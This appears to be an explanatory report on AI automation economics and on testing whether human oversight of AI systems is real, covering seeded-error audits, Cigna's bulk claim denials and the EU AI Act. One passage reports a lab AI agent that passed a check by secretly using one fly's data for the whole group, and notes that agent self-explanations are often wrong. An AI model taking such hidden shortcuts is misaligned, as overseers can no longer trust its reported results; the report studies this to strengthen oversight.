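Each firm automates until the cost of fitting in one more task equals the gain. It therefore automates a share (s − l/N)/k of its tasks, which here is 0.7 − 0.035, or 66.5%. If the ten firms decided jointly, they would count the whole $35 and automate only (s − l)/k, or 35%. The gap grows with the number of competitors. A monopolist would automate 35% of its tasks, two firms would each automate 52.5%, and the share approaches 70% as the number of firms increases.

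The next table gives a firm's average change in profit per task, compared with a market in which nobody automates.

| This firm automates | The other nine automate 35% | The other nine automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 35% of its tasks | +$6.13 | −$3.80 |
| 66.5% of its tasks | +$11.09 | +$1.16 |

Whatever the other nine firms do, each firm earns $4.96 more per task by automating 66.5%. All ten therefore do so, and each ends up with $1.16 instead of the $6.13 it could have earned. Firms that understand the problem still automate, because a firm that holds back alone loses money. In *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.*, Ganz (2026) sees this as an example of Marx's idea of coercive competition, in which firms act rationally to survive and together damage the conditions they all depend on.

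The model covers a single sector in a single period, with identical firms and perfectly interchangeable tasks. Falk and Tsoukalas argue that most of these simplifications understate the problem, since layoffs in one sector also reduce spending in others. They also acknowledge that displacement has not been large or fast enough to make the effect visible, and they describe a vulnerability rather than a current crisis. Falling profits during mass layoffs would be the sign to look for, because a technology that cuts costs normally raises profits.

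Their remedy is a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that automating it imposes on the firm's competitors. In the example, the tax is $31.50, which reduces the firm's gain from automating from $66.50 to $35. The firm then chooses 35% automation without any agreement with its rivals. A tax on profits wouldn't change the firm's choice, because it takes the same percentage at every level of automation. Agreements between firms fail because each firm gains by breaking them. Giving workers shares in the company narrows the gap, because they spend part of the profits, but does not close it.

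Falk and Tsoukalas's stronger claim, that only such a tax can solve the problem, goes too far even within their model. If displaced workers recovered all their income, l would be zero and the gap would disappear. If they moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely, since workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting earnings losses. In an early version of their abstract, they wrote that "only" an automation tax could correct the distortion, but in the version that Ganz quotes in August 2026, they write that such a tax can.

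Falk and Tsoukalas also define universal basic income narrowly, as an equal payment to everyone, which raises spending by the same amount however much firms automate. The newsletter Forward Future objects that their conclusion follows from this definition. Payments that replace the income of displaced workers do reduce over-automation in the model, and Falk and Tsoukalas caution against applying their result to every kind of basic income.

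### When the best choice depends on other companies

In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a firm automates the same share whatever its competitors do. In *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026), a firm's best choice depends on what its competitors do. The paper considers local service firms, such as law practices and design studios, that already use AI and must decide whether to keep their teams. A team costs the same in good years and bad, but lets the firm charge more and keep more of each dollar of sales. Automated work earns a smaller margin, but the firm pays for it only when orders come in.

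A team is worth keeping if the firm sells enough for the team's higher margin to outweigh the salaries it would save by automating. Suppose a law practice keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales after AI fees with a full team, and 70 cents if it automates. Automating saves $200,000 in salaries. With sales of $1.2 million, the team's higher margin brings in an extra $240,000, so keeping the team is $40,000 more profitable. If sales fall to $800,000, the extra margin is only $160,000, and automating is more profitable.

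Those sales depend partly on what other local employers pay their staff. If all firms keep their teams, staff spend enough locally to make every team worthwhile. If all firms automate, money flows to an AI supplier elsewhere, sales shrink, and no firm can afford to rebuild its team alone. Both situations are stable, although every firm earns more when all keep their teams. Which one occurs can depend on what firms expect, because a firm that expects its neighbours to cut staff has good reason to cut its own.

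This changes the remedy. Falk and Tsoukalas's tax has to stay as long as displaced workers lose income, though it can shrink as more of them find comparable work. Banerjee and Wang propose a temporary transfer from firms that automate to firms that keep teams, similar to California's system in which makers of conventional cars buy credits from makers of electric cars. The transfer costs the government nothing. Once all the teams are back, keeping them is profitable, so the transfer falls to zero.

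Local ownership reduces over-automation in Falk and Tsoukalas's model, because owners spend part of their profits in the sector. But in Banerjee and Wang's model it can make the trap more likely, because the AI fees leave the region regardless of who owns the firms.

Banerjee and Wang's result depends on their assumption that a team raises the quality of the service by a larger percentage than it raises the cost of AI per job. This may be true of a law practice whose clients want a person to answer for the advice, but it is doubtful for tasks like the fact-checking experiment, where giving people the final say would lower accuracy. The mechanism is also weaker for a national insurer, whose customers mostly live far from its offices.

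### Does the lost spending really disappear?

Many economists reject the idea that automation reduces total demand. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (Albrecht, 2026) criticises a popular scenario by Citrini Research in which AI layoffs cause an economic crisis by 2028. Falk and Tsoukalas cite the same scenario, though Albrecht does not discuss their paper. Albrecht argues that every dollar of output is income for someone. If less goes to workers, more goes to owners, who spend or invest it, for instance in data centres. Automation also lowers prices, so people can buy more with the same money.

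Falk and Tsoukalas partly answer this. If the owners in the example spend half their profits on the sector's own products, the formula for that case gives an automation rate of 63.6%, barely below 66.5%, because each firm still receives only a tenth of any extra spending. But in a one-sector model, money paid to data-centre builders counts as lost, although it is income for them. The model also measures spending in dollars rather than goods, and Falk and Tsoukalas accept that it understates what consumers gain when better AI lowers prices. Their case that competitors can reduce one another's profits is therefore stronger than any case that the whole country becomes poorer.

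Other critics doubt that displaced workers stay poor. ITIF (2026), a US technology think tank, expects most of them to move into new occupations, as in earlier waves of technological change. Tax Foundation writers point out in a Fortune commentary (2026) that US employers recorded about 63 million hires and 63 million separations in 2025, and that workers' share of national income has stayed roughly stable over the past century. However, the number of hires doesn't show whether the new jobs pay as well as the old ones. If displaced workers recovered 80% of their income, the ten firms would automate 69% of tasks when 60% would be best for them, a much smaller gap than if workers recovered 30%.

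Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models a whole economy in which prices adjust and households save and own shares. In the model, automation lowers consumption if it hits low-skilled workers hard, makes retraining more difficult and sends its profits to few owners. It raises consumption if productivity gains are larger and ownership is broader. A rough comparison with US data places the US near the boundary between these outcomes. Bayraktar chose several key parameters to create contrasting scenarios, so the results are weak evidence for either outcome, but they do show that price adjustment and investment don't guarantee a good one.

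A single company can do little about this, even if Falk and Tsoukalas are right. In their example, a firm bears $3.50 of lost demand for every $70 it saves, so an executive has no financial reason to keep reviewers for the sake of the wider economy. Uncaught errors and lost expertise are a better argument inside the company because the company pays for those itself.

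## Habits, beliefs and internal politics that weaken oversight

An insurer could charge the cost of wrongful refusals to its claims department and still have reviewers who never stop a decision. Engineers may have built the review screen without asking an adjuster what belongs on it. Managers may expect to abolish the review next year, or earn a bonus when staff use more AI. Staff may remember that the last person who delayed a launch was punished for it. These problems don't appear in a budget, but they can deprive reviewers of the expertise, time, evidence, authority or protection they need.

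### What 51 successful projects can show

Much of the evidence on these habits comes from the Stanford study of 51 deployments, which Pereira and colleagues published in April 2026. They interviewed executives and project leaders at 41 organisations in seven countries, for at least an hour per company, and also used internal documents from the companies. The study included only projects in which the AI system was in regular use, teams had relied on it for at least three months, the company had measured a benefit, and other teams could copy it.

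All 51 cases are therefore successes, described mostly by the people who led them. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Although 61% of the projects followed an earlier failure, the sample leaves out companies that failed and gave up, so it can't show whether an earlier failure makes success more likely.

The finding that 77% of the hardest challenges were organisational should also be read with care. The figure includes data quality, which is partly a technical problem, and projects that failed outright because of the technology did not qualify for the study. The interview dates are also uncertain. The methodology section gives August 2025 to February 2026, while the chapter on AI agents gives August 2024 to January 2025, when models were much weaker.

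The study is more reliable on what sponsors, the executives who back a project, believe and do. Several of their beliefs matter for oversight.

### Leaving out the people who know the work

A translation company in the study tried twice to use AI for recruiting. The first system failed because its builders had not accounted for bias in the screening and had assumed AI would fix a broken process. On the second attempt, the chief executive took charge instead of leaving the project to the chief technology officer, and the team mapped the whole recruiting workflow before applying AI to it. The time spent on each role fell from three hours to three minutes. At a professional services company, apparently the same one, the head of talent also decided how to measure success.

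Several things changed between the two attempts, so it isn't clear which mattered most. But engineers working alone may produce systems that are hard to oversee because they can measure how often the software agrees with old records, but usually can't tell which disagreements are serious or which records were wrong. The logistics company that automated its invoices had 750 invoice templates, most of them repetitive, and nobody had ever reviewed them. Software that matched every invoice to the right template would have scored well while leaving the repetitive templates in place.

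Engineers at a semiconductor manufacturer built AI agents for data analysis that worked in demonstrations but not in production. They had designed the agents for their own use cases, without coordinating with other departments or agreeing on shared standards.

An insurer can spot this early by checking whether anyone from the claims department attends the project meetings. If adjusters first see the system at a training session the week before launch, they have had no say in what counts as an error or what a reviewer gets to see. An experienced adjuster should decide both and share control of the project from the start. Pereira and colleagues report that joint sponsorship by business and technical leaders was decisive in eight of the Stanford cases.

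This is harder than it appears, because the people who know the work best are usually the busiest. At the logistics company, they checked AI outputs on top of their normal jobs. One executive told Pereira and colleagues that the company's biggest problem was a shortage of people who understood both the process and the AI. Unless the insurer takes other work off its best adjusters, they will probably attend meetings but contribute little else.

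### Treating review as a temporary stage

Many companies see human review as a temporary step that they will remove when the AI is good enough. A financial services company in the Stanford study uses AI to produce marketing material, with people doing the last 20% of the work. This cut the time to launch a campaign from seven weeks to six hours, and the company expects the human share to shrink towards zero. The same idea appears in management research. *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations* (Yalcinkaya and Bidwell, 2026) reviews 197 scholarly articles and describes how detailed records of AI decisions could help companies move from human involvement "toward increasing autonomy".

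The expectation that AI will soon need no human review may well be correct. In the fact-checking experiment, people could help on far fewer statements when the model was newer. But this belief weakens review in the meantime. Managers who expect review to end next year don't want to spend money on training reviewers or improving their screens, and ambitious adjusters look for other jobs. Those who remain catch fewer mistakes. The records then show few overrides, which looks like proof that the AI no longer needs checking, so review ends whether or not the AI has improved.

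A typical warning sign is a project plan with an end date for review but no error rate that the AI has to reach first. The insurer can replace the date with a condition. Suppose it will stop reviewing a type of claim once the AI gets fewer than 0.5% of them wrong. An experienced adjuster decides a random sample of claims from scratch, without seeing the AI's answer, and compares the results. If the true error rate were 0.5%, the chance of finding no mistakes in n claims would be:

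0.995ⁿ

This falls below 5% at about 600 claims, so a clean sample of 600 is good evidence that the AI meets the condition, if the adjuster's decisions are right. A clean sample of 60 would only rule out error rates above roughly 5%, ten times the limit.

The condition should also state what would bring the reviewers back, such as a new kind of policy or a new version of the model. For some work, an average error rate is the wrong condition. One bad advertisement that reaches millions of customers can cost more than thousands of good ones earn, and if such mistakes are rare, a sample of 600 could easily miss them.

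### Targets and bonuses for using AI

Some employers now reward AI use in itself. According to the *Washington Post*, as summarised in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026), they require staff to use a set number of tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process) or spend a set amount of time on AI platforms. The usual justification is that people stick to their routines unless someone pushes them.

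*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers about 5,000 employees at a large medical-device company in China and draws on the text and time of every query they sent to the company's AI assistant. In the first month, when use was voluntary, only 14.8% tried it. The company then required 200 queries a month from everyone. It warned employees who missed the target, and repeat offenders faced a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay. Three months later, 59.1% had used the assistant at least once.

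Many of them were filling a quota. Queries surged in the last days of each month, and 31% were either exact repeats or had nothing to do with work. In July 2025 headquarters lowered the target from 200 to 100 after branches complained that meeting it took too much time.

| Among employees who used the assistant | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped exactly at the target | 12% | 11% |
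| Went more than 10% beyond it | 5% | 25% |
| Share of queries that were repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

Headquarters announced the lower target in an informal memo, which branches interpreted differently. Nineteen branches adopted it at once, and fifteen still enforced the old target in December. Gong and colleagues could therefore compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target reduced use by about 29 queries per employee, 26 of which were repeated or off-task. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

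Employees lost only about three useful queries each, but the estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a loss of up to twelve. The sales figures cover just eight branches and don't show whether salespeople gained time, used the AI better or both. The company also introduced the original quota everywhere at once, so there is no comparison with having no quota. A quota may be a reasonable way to get people to try a tool, but this one was too high and led the company to overestimate how much its staff relied on AI.

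The study didn't measure whether employees checked the AI's answers, which matters most for oversight. A quota could plausibly discourage checking. An adjuster who is credited for each estimate requested from the AI gets no credit for spending twenty minutes finding out that one is wrong. An adjuster who concludes that the AI is no use for flood claims, and stops using it for them, falls behind on the target.

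Technology companies have had similar trouble with rankings, even without fines. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by the tokens they used. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million per worker. At Amazon, some employees had AI agents perform pointless tasks to climb an unofficial ranking. Amazon had told staff that the ranking would not affect their performance reviews, but several suspected that managers looked at it anyway. A Microsoft engineer quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* admitted to inflating their token count purely out of fear that it would look too low.

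Amazon dropped its ranking in May 2026 and published new guidance for its engineers in October. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that an engineer whose work doesn't benefit from current AI should document why and tell their manager, because this is "a finding, not a failing". This is a good rule for any company, because when engineers explain why they refuse to use AI, the company learns where the AI is weak.

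But Amazon has kept the measures that it criticises. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, reports a target for more than 80% of developers to use AI every week. Amazon defends the measures by saying that they have so far correlated well with results and that teams which don't adopt AI are falling behind. It asks managers to find out why the 10% of teams that use AI least use it so little, and whether the 10% that use it most deliver more. This is more sensible than a leaderboard, but an engineer who reports that AI doesn't help is likely to be in the group under scrutiny for low use, and the guidance leaves open whether usage affects promotions.

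Rewarding employees for using AI can also push work onto their colleagues. Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, had told staff that using AI was a basic expectation. In September 2026 he complained of "slop grenades", AI-written emails and code that other employees have to review. Sending this material raises the sender's usage figures and leaves reviewers with less time for each item.

Employees may have good reason to hide their AI use. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. Supervisors trusted the report 68% of the time if the employee had not used AI, and 24% of the time if the employee had. If real managers react in the same way, a company with a usage target rewards employees for using AI and penalises them for being open about it. A reviewer who doesn't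 know that AI wrote a report can't look for the mistakes that AI tends to make.

A company that wants a target anyway should keep it low, end it after a trial period and read a sample of the queries instead of just counting them.

### When an objection counts as resistance

Pereira and colleagues asked executives where resistance to AI projects came from. Legal, HR, risk and compliance departments were the most frequent source, at 35%, ahead of the employees who would use the AI, at 23%. Workers' fear of being replaced came up in only two cases, though workers may not tell executives about it.

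The label "resistance" reflects the sponsor's point of view. Lawyers who worried about liability were doing their jobs, as were risk and compliance teams who worried about regulators. The translation company's first recruiting system failed partly because nobody had dealt with bias. An HR manager who delayed it for that reason would have been right, even though the sponsor might have complained of resistance.

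An objection can improve a project, as happened at a large US retail bank. Regulators had placed the bank under consent orders, which are binding agreements to correct past compliance failures. Its policy banned software outside its own network, which ruled out the cloud-based AI it wanted for a customer assistant. The team solved this by replacing names, account numbers and amounts with invented ones before a message left the bank, and restoring the real ones when the answer returned. The bank got its assistant without giving customers' financial details to an outside company.

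Caution can also be unproductive. An executive at a large bank described spending almost all their time on risk and controls, "where everyone is very afraid to do anything". Slow approval also leads employees to use AI without permission, so a compliance department that takes a year to approve anything may oversee very little of the AI in use. In 15% of the Stanford cases, interviewees mentioned employees using AI tools without permission. The semiconductor manufacturer found 1,500 or 1,600 tools in use, and some doctors adopted transcription software on their own because their hospitals took too long to evaluate it.

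The study cannot show how much of the resistance was justified. Pereira and colleagues selected projects that had succeeded, so their sample could not include any that security requirements had stopped, rightly or wrongly. This explains why they found no such case among the 12 projects for which they had full information.

Pereira and colleagues recommend "mandates, not persuasion" for dealing with these departments. In the cases they describe, companies made AI adoption a corporate goal that affected pay, and assured legal and HR staff that they wouldn't be blamed if a project failed. The departments then found ways to help. Pereira and colleagues add that these departments often became supporters when they helped govern the AI instead of just being told to approve it.

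These remedies affect oversight very differently. A role in governance lets a lawyer raise a problem while it is still easy to fix, whereas a bonus for adoption gives the same lawyer a financial reason to stay quiet. Suppose a lawyer at the insurer notices that the AI refuses more claims from one part of town. Reporting this could delay the launch and cost the whole department its bonus. The company would see less resistance with either remedy, and the study doesn't distinguish departments that had become convinced from those that had merely stopped objecting.

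Freeing lawyers from blame is reasonable only if someone else, most obviously the sponsor, clearly takes responsibility. Otherwise the company removes a reason for caution without replacing it.

### Who gets permission to fail

Pereira and colleagues found no case in which a company punished anyone for a failed AI project. Where they could trace who led each attempt, the executive who had led the failed one also led the successful one. Nearly three quarters of the projects in the study deliberately started small, which made failures cheap and easier to admit.

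This tolerance is valuable, but the study reports it only for people who try to launch something and has no similar finding about people who try to stop a launch. A company can forgive an executive for a failed pilot and still pass over the analyst who predicted the failure for promotion.

Losses that oversight prevents are hard to see. If an analyst delays a launch by a month and prevents a lawsuit, the company records only the delay. Once one analyst has lost a promotion over such a delay, others will be reluctant to raise concerns. An empty incident log can then mean that nothing went wrong or that employees are afraid to report problems. Fear is the more likely explanation if launches are never delayed and managers keep hearing about mistakes from customers first.

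The insurer could require anyone who objects to a launch to write down what might go wrong and what evidence or change would resolve the objection. The objector would get an answer by a fixed date. An executive could overrule the objection but would have to sign a written explanation. A year later, the insurer would compare the objections with what happened. This would protect people who raise real problems and expose objections that no evidence could satisfy.

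Complaints can be worth acting on before anyone has proved them right. The medical-device company lowered its quota because employees found it burdensome, before headquarters had looked at any of the queries. Only later analysis showed how many of them were worthless.

### The car plant where workers could stop the line

A car plant in Fremont, California, is a well-known example of a workplace that changed how workers reported problems. General Motors closed it in 1982, after years of strikes, absenteeism and poor quality. It reopened in 1984 as New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), a joint venture between GM and Toyota, with Toyota running the factory. Most of the workers Toyota hired had worked there under GM, and they kept their union.

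Under GM, keeping the line moving had come first, and workers let defective cars pass for someone to repair later. At NUMMI, any worker who saw a problem could pull a cord to call a team leader. If the two couldn't fix the problem before the car reached the end of the work station, the line stopped. The team then looked for the cause so the defect wouldn't come back. Pulling the cord was part of the job, and managers were supposed to respond with help instead of blame. NUMMI also committed to avoiding layoffs, so workers who found a faster method had less reason to fear for their jobs.

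NUMMI achieved results quickly. In *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), Womack, Jones and Roos reported that it needed 19 hours to assemble a car in 1987, compared with 31 at a GM plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, and 16 at Toyota's plant in Takaoka, Japan. NUMMI's cars had about as few assembly defects as Takaoka's.

During the same decade, GM spent tens of billions of dollars on new factories and automation. Its highly automated Detroit-Hamtramck plant became notorious for robots that painted each other instead of the cars. GM had no real plan for using what its managers learned at NUMMI. When it tried to introduce the system at its Van Nuys plant in Los Angeles, many workers saw teamwork as a threat to their seniority and jobs, and managers were reluctant to give up control. GM closed Van Nuys in 1992. With help from NUMMI veterans, it adopted much of the system, but only after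 many years.

NUMMI is good evidence that the same workers may hide problems under one management and report them under another. It is weaker evidence that the cord itself made the difference, because Toyota also changed the training, the car, the suppliers and the way managers behaved, and two years of unemployment had probably made the workers more willing to try something new. Van Nuys suggests that a company can't get the same results by copying only the visible parts of the system. Similarly, a stop button may not help someone who reviews an AI's work if everyone knows that the manager will be furious when they press it.

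The comparison doesn't show that automation fails, because GM's robots were crude by today's standards and Toyota used automation too, including machines that stopped themselves when something went wrong. Errors are also harder to notice in insurance claims than on an assembly line. A line worker could often see or feel that a door didn't fit, but a wrongly refused claim looks just like a correctly refused one, so even an adjuster who is free to stop the system may not know when to do it.

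## Testing whether existing human oversight is real

An insurer can easily prove that an adjuster approved every claim, because the software logs each click. It is much harder to prove that the adjuster would have stopped a wrong decision. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for oversight in which reviewers only appear to be in control. They recommend testing what reviewers can stop instead of counting completed reviews.

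Few organisations have a ready-made test of human oversight. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models and found that researchers often call for human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule the AI. It also found no shared way of measuring oversight.

### An audit of the five conditions

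A board member, a regulator or a workers' representative could carry out the following audit without knowing how the AI works. A board member can order the records, while a workers' representative may have to negotiate for them but will probably hear more from the reviewers.

| Condition | What to ask for | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Reviewers' experience, and their results on old cases decided without the AI | An organisational chart, or a certificate from a short course on the software |
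| Time | Cases per shift, and the time spent on each case | "As long as they need", or a single average |
| Evidence | The review screen, and a log of the documents reviewers opened | A screen with only the AI's verdict and summary |
| Authority | What happened after each override, and who can pause the system | Managers reverse most overrides, or nobody knows how to pause the system |
| Protection | Targets, appraisals and pay of the reviewers who override most | Overrides count against a reviewer's speed target |

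The auditor should choose the cases, because a company that picks its own examples will pick good ones. It is better to draw 30 case numbers at random and follow each from the AI's output to the letter the customer received.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough to show human oversight is real. At an insurer, for example, a chart shows who is responsible for refusing claims, but not whether that person can recognise a wrong refusal. The insurer could test this by giving each reviewer 20 old claims with known outcomes.

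An auditor can test whether reviewers have enough time by comparing the time available for each case with the time a proper check takes. A reviewer who handles 400 cases in a seven-hour shift has 63 seconds for each, without breaks. That is enough to check that a payment matches an invoice. But if a claim takes five minutes to check properly, the reviewer can check only 84 in a shift and is approving the other 316 without checking them. The auditor can estimate how long a claim takes by timing an experienced adjuster on a few typical ones.

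An average can also hide how a reviewer divides the time. Someone who spends ten seconds on each of 390 claims and 35 minutes on each of the other ten still averages about a minute per claim. This could be sensible if the ten were the risky claims, but useless if they just had the most paperwork.

A log of opened documents can show that an adjuster didn't check the photographs, but it can't show that they did, because an adjuster can open a photograph without looking at it. To test whether adjusters have authority, the auditor should read some of the overrides that managers reversed, because the managers may have been right. It is a warning sign if an override needs a written explanation and a manager's signature while an approval needs one click.

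Protection for reviewers who object is the hardest condition to document because no company has a written policy of punishing them. The auditor can compare the appraisals of reviewers who often override the AI with those of their colleagues, but in a team of twelve, any difference could be due to chance. Private interviews will probably reveal more. It helps to ask each reviewer to describe the last AI decision they stopped and what happened afterwards.

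Some problems only show up across many cases. If the AI refuses more claims from one part of town, each refusal may look reasonable to the adjuster who sees it. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish reviewing single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone watches results over days or weeks and can have the system retrained or redesigned. The auditor should ask who does this at the insurer and what they last changed as a result.

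### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Companies may offer a low override rate as evidence that their AI is reliable. Suppose the insurer's adjusters override 60 of 10,000 AI decisions, and all 60 overrides are correct. The override rate, 0.6%, is then the AI's error rate times the share of errors that the adjusters catch. The AI could be wrong in 0.6% of cases with the adjusters catching every error, or wrong in 6% of cases with the adjusters catching only one error in ten.

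| AI's error rate | Share of errors caught | Overrides per 10,000 | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 100% | 60 | 0 |
| 2% | 30% | 60 | 140 |
| 6% | 10% | 60 | 540 |

An insurer in any of these situations could truthfully report that its staff accept 99.4% of the AI's decisions. Kasneci and Kasneci also point out that a high rate of unchanged approvals may reflect either a strong model or review that is only a formality. A high override rate is no better evidence of real oversight, since reviewers may be overturning correct decisions.

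A change in the override rate is more informative. If overrides fall by half in the month when the insurer doubles each adjuster's caseload, and the AI and the mix of claims stay the same, the adjusters have probably stopped checking the AI's output.

### Planting known errors

To tell these situations apart, the auditor has to measure the catch rate directly. Auditors usually do this by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the AI's real outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch.

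Suppose the insurer plants 50 errors and the adjusters catch 15, a catch rate of 30%. If the AI is wrong in 2% of 10,000 claims, the adjusters can be expected to catch 60 of its 200 mistakes and miss 140. The insurer doesn't need to know the AI's error rate beforehand, because it can estimate the rate from the overrides. If adjusters made 60 correct overrides and catch 30% of errors, the AI made about 60 / 0.30 = 200 mistakes.

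A test with 50 seeded errors gives only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 19% to 44%, so between 112 and 162 mistakes could be getting through. With ten seeded errors and three catches, the interval would run from 11% to 60%, too wide to be of much use. But the 50-error test is enough to rule out the claim that the adjusters catch nearly everything.

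The errors seeded to test reviewers have to be as hard to spot as the AI's real ones. An obvious error, such as a $4 million repair estimate for a kitchen tap, would make the reviewers look more careful than they are. The best source of test errors is the AI's own past mistakes, which experienced adjusters can find by deciding a random sample of claims from scratch. This method still misses mistakes that nobody recognised, so the true catch rate is probably lower than the measured one.

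Several other details affect the result:

- The test also needs cases that the AI is known to have got right, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 50 errors.
- Seeded errors should be rare, since people look harder when mistakes are frequent. At one in every 200 cases, planting 50 takes 10,000 cases, or 25 shifts of 400.
- The software has to intercept a seeded error after the review, so that no customer receives a false refusal.
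- Reviewers should know that the company plants errors, but not when or where. Otherwise the test will feel like a trap, and they may stop trusting the people who run it.

If the catch rate is low, the insurer can find out which condition is missing by giving similar seeded errors to a few adjusters who have ten minutes for each claim. If they catch 80%, the others lack time. If they catch 30%, the problem is more likely to be their expertise or what the screen shows them. Paying bonuses for catching seeded errors is a separate question from measurement, and it changes how reviewers behave.

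### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a claims review system at the US health insurer Cigna. PXDX automatically approved certain claims if they had the correct diagnosis codes. Cigna's doctors could deny flagged claims in batches, without opening the patients' files. According to Becker's Payer Issues' summary, *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that processing 50 claims took ten seconds.

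At 1.2 seconds per claim, a single doctor could have denied all 300,000 claims in 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. Cigna had adopted the software more than a decade earlier, so it was nothing like today's AI. Insurance executives told ProPublica that similar systems had existed throughout the industry.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. Patients sued in California the same year. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* quotes Cigna's argument that the lawsuits rest on "a fundamental misunderstanding" of how the process works and when Cigna uses it. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PXDX is an "algorithm".

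The plaintiffs allege in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that Cigna's doctors denied thousands of claims in bulk without meaningful medical review. At the end of March 2025, a federal judge dismissed their claims for denied benefits but let part of the lawsuit continue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, but the California court had not yet decided whether the reviews were adequate. That month's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) mentions a second class action in Connecticut and a California trial date of 30 November 2027.

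If ProPublica's figures are right, the doctors added very little to Cigna's claim reviews. If a wrong code was enough to deny a claim, the step needed no medical training and Cigna could have automated it openly. If denials required medical judgement, 1.2 seconds was far too short. The doctors were qualified to judge the claims, so an audit would have had to check the timestamps and unopened files, not just their expertise, to find the problem.

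### Why a human in the loop is not enough for AI agents

Cigna's doctors had to judge one decision at a time, but an AI agent takes many steps to reach a result, and a mistake in any of them may not be visible at the end. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that it is therefore not enough to put a human somewhere in the process (a "human in the loop").

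They argue that someone who gives an agent a goal also leaves it to decide how to reach that goal. The agent may misread the goal, make a bad plan or carry out a good plan badly. To step in, the user has to know what the agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, and be able to restrict or redirect it. Agent builders often provide a pause button or an approval prompt but neglect the rest, and a pause button doesn't help a user who can't tell when to use it.

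Recording everything doesn't solve this, because the record can take too long to read. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a team of five agents, was asked which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take a reviewer half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Asking an agent to explain itself is quicker, but such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

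Passi and Singh observed a hidden mistake at a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents. Researchers there asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used the data from one fly for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the results fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

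An insurer's agent could make the same kind of mistake by estimating the damage to five rooms from photographs of one. If the rooms were equally wet, the total would be correct and no adjuster would object. If only the kitchen had flooded, the agent would overpay. The auditor could test for this by giving the agent claims on which a likely shortcut produces a wrong answer, such as a house with one wet room and four dry ones. Planting wrong totals among the agent's outputs wouldn't reveal the problem. Such test claims take less time than reading thousands of words of logs, but they find only the shortcuts that someone has thought of.

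Reviewers can also look for quick signs that something has gone wrong. In another task at the laboratory, the agent had to work out when a walking fly's legs were on the ground. The lead researcher first checked a simple graph of the two front legs. These should alternate, so if they didn't, an earlier step in the analysis was wrong. The graph would miss some errors, such as one that shifted every label by a single video frame, because the result would still look plausible. An auditor can ask the insurer's adjusters what they check first in an agent's work. If they can name only the final total, they are reviewing very little.

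For agents, the audit should also cover the contract with the software supplier. Passi and Singh recommend that, before adopting an agent, companies demand access to the relevant logs and a right to independent assessment, and decide who can halt the agent or withdraw its passwords. Assuming that the supplier would help if something went wrong is not enough. Without these arrangements, the user can become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

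The fieldwork took place in a research laboratory, not a company, and didn't measure how often agents take such shortcuts. It does support the conclusion that checking outputs can miss serious faults. Passi and Singh go further, arguing that human oversight will always be necessary because better agents will fail less often but never stop failing. This doesn't follow, because a rare failure may cost less than the review needed to find it.

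### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The European Union's AI Act legally requires part of this audit for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring and in assessing people's credit. Whether an insurer's claims software counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose and how the insurer uses it.

Article 14 applies to providers, the companies that develop an AI system or have it developed and put it on the market under their own name. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises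 the rule on automation bias because it falls mainly on providers and will be hard to enforce. An insurer's adjusters may understand automation bias but still have only 63 seconds for each claim.

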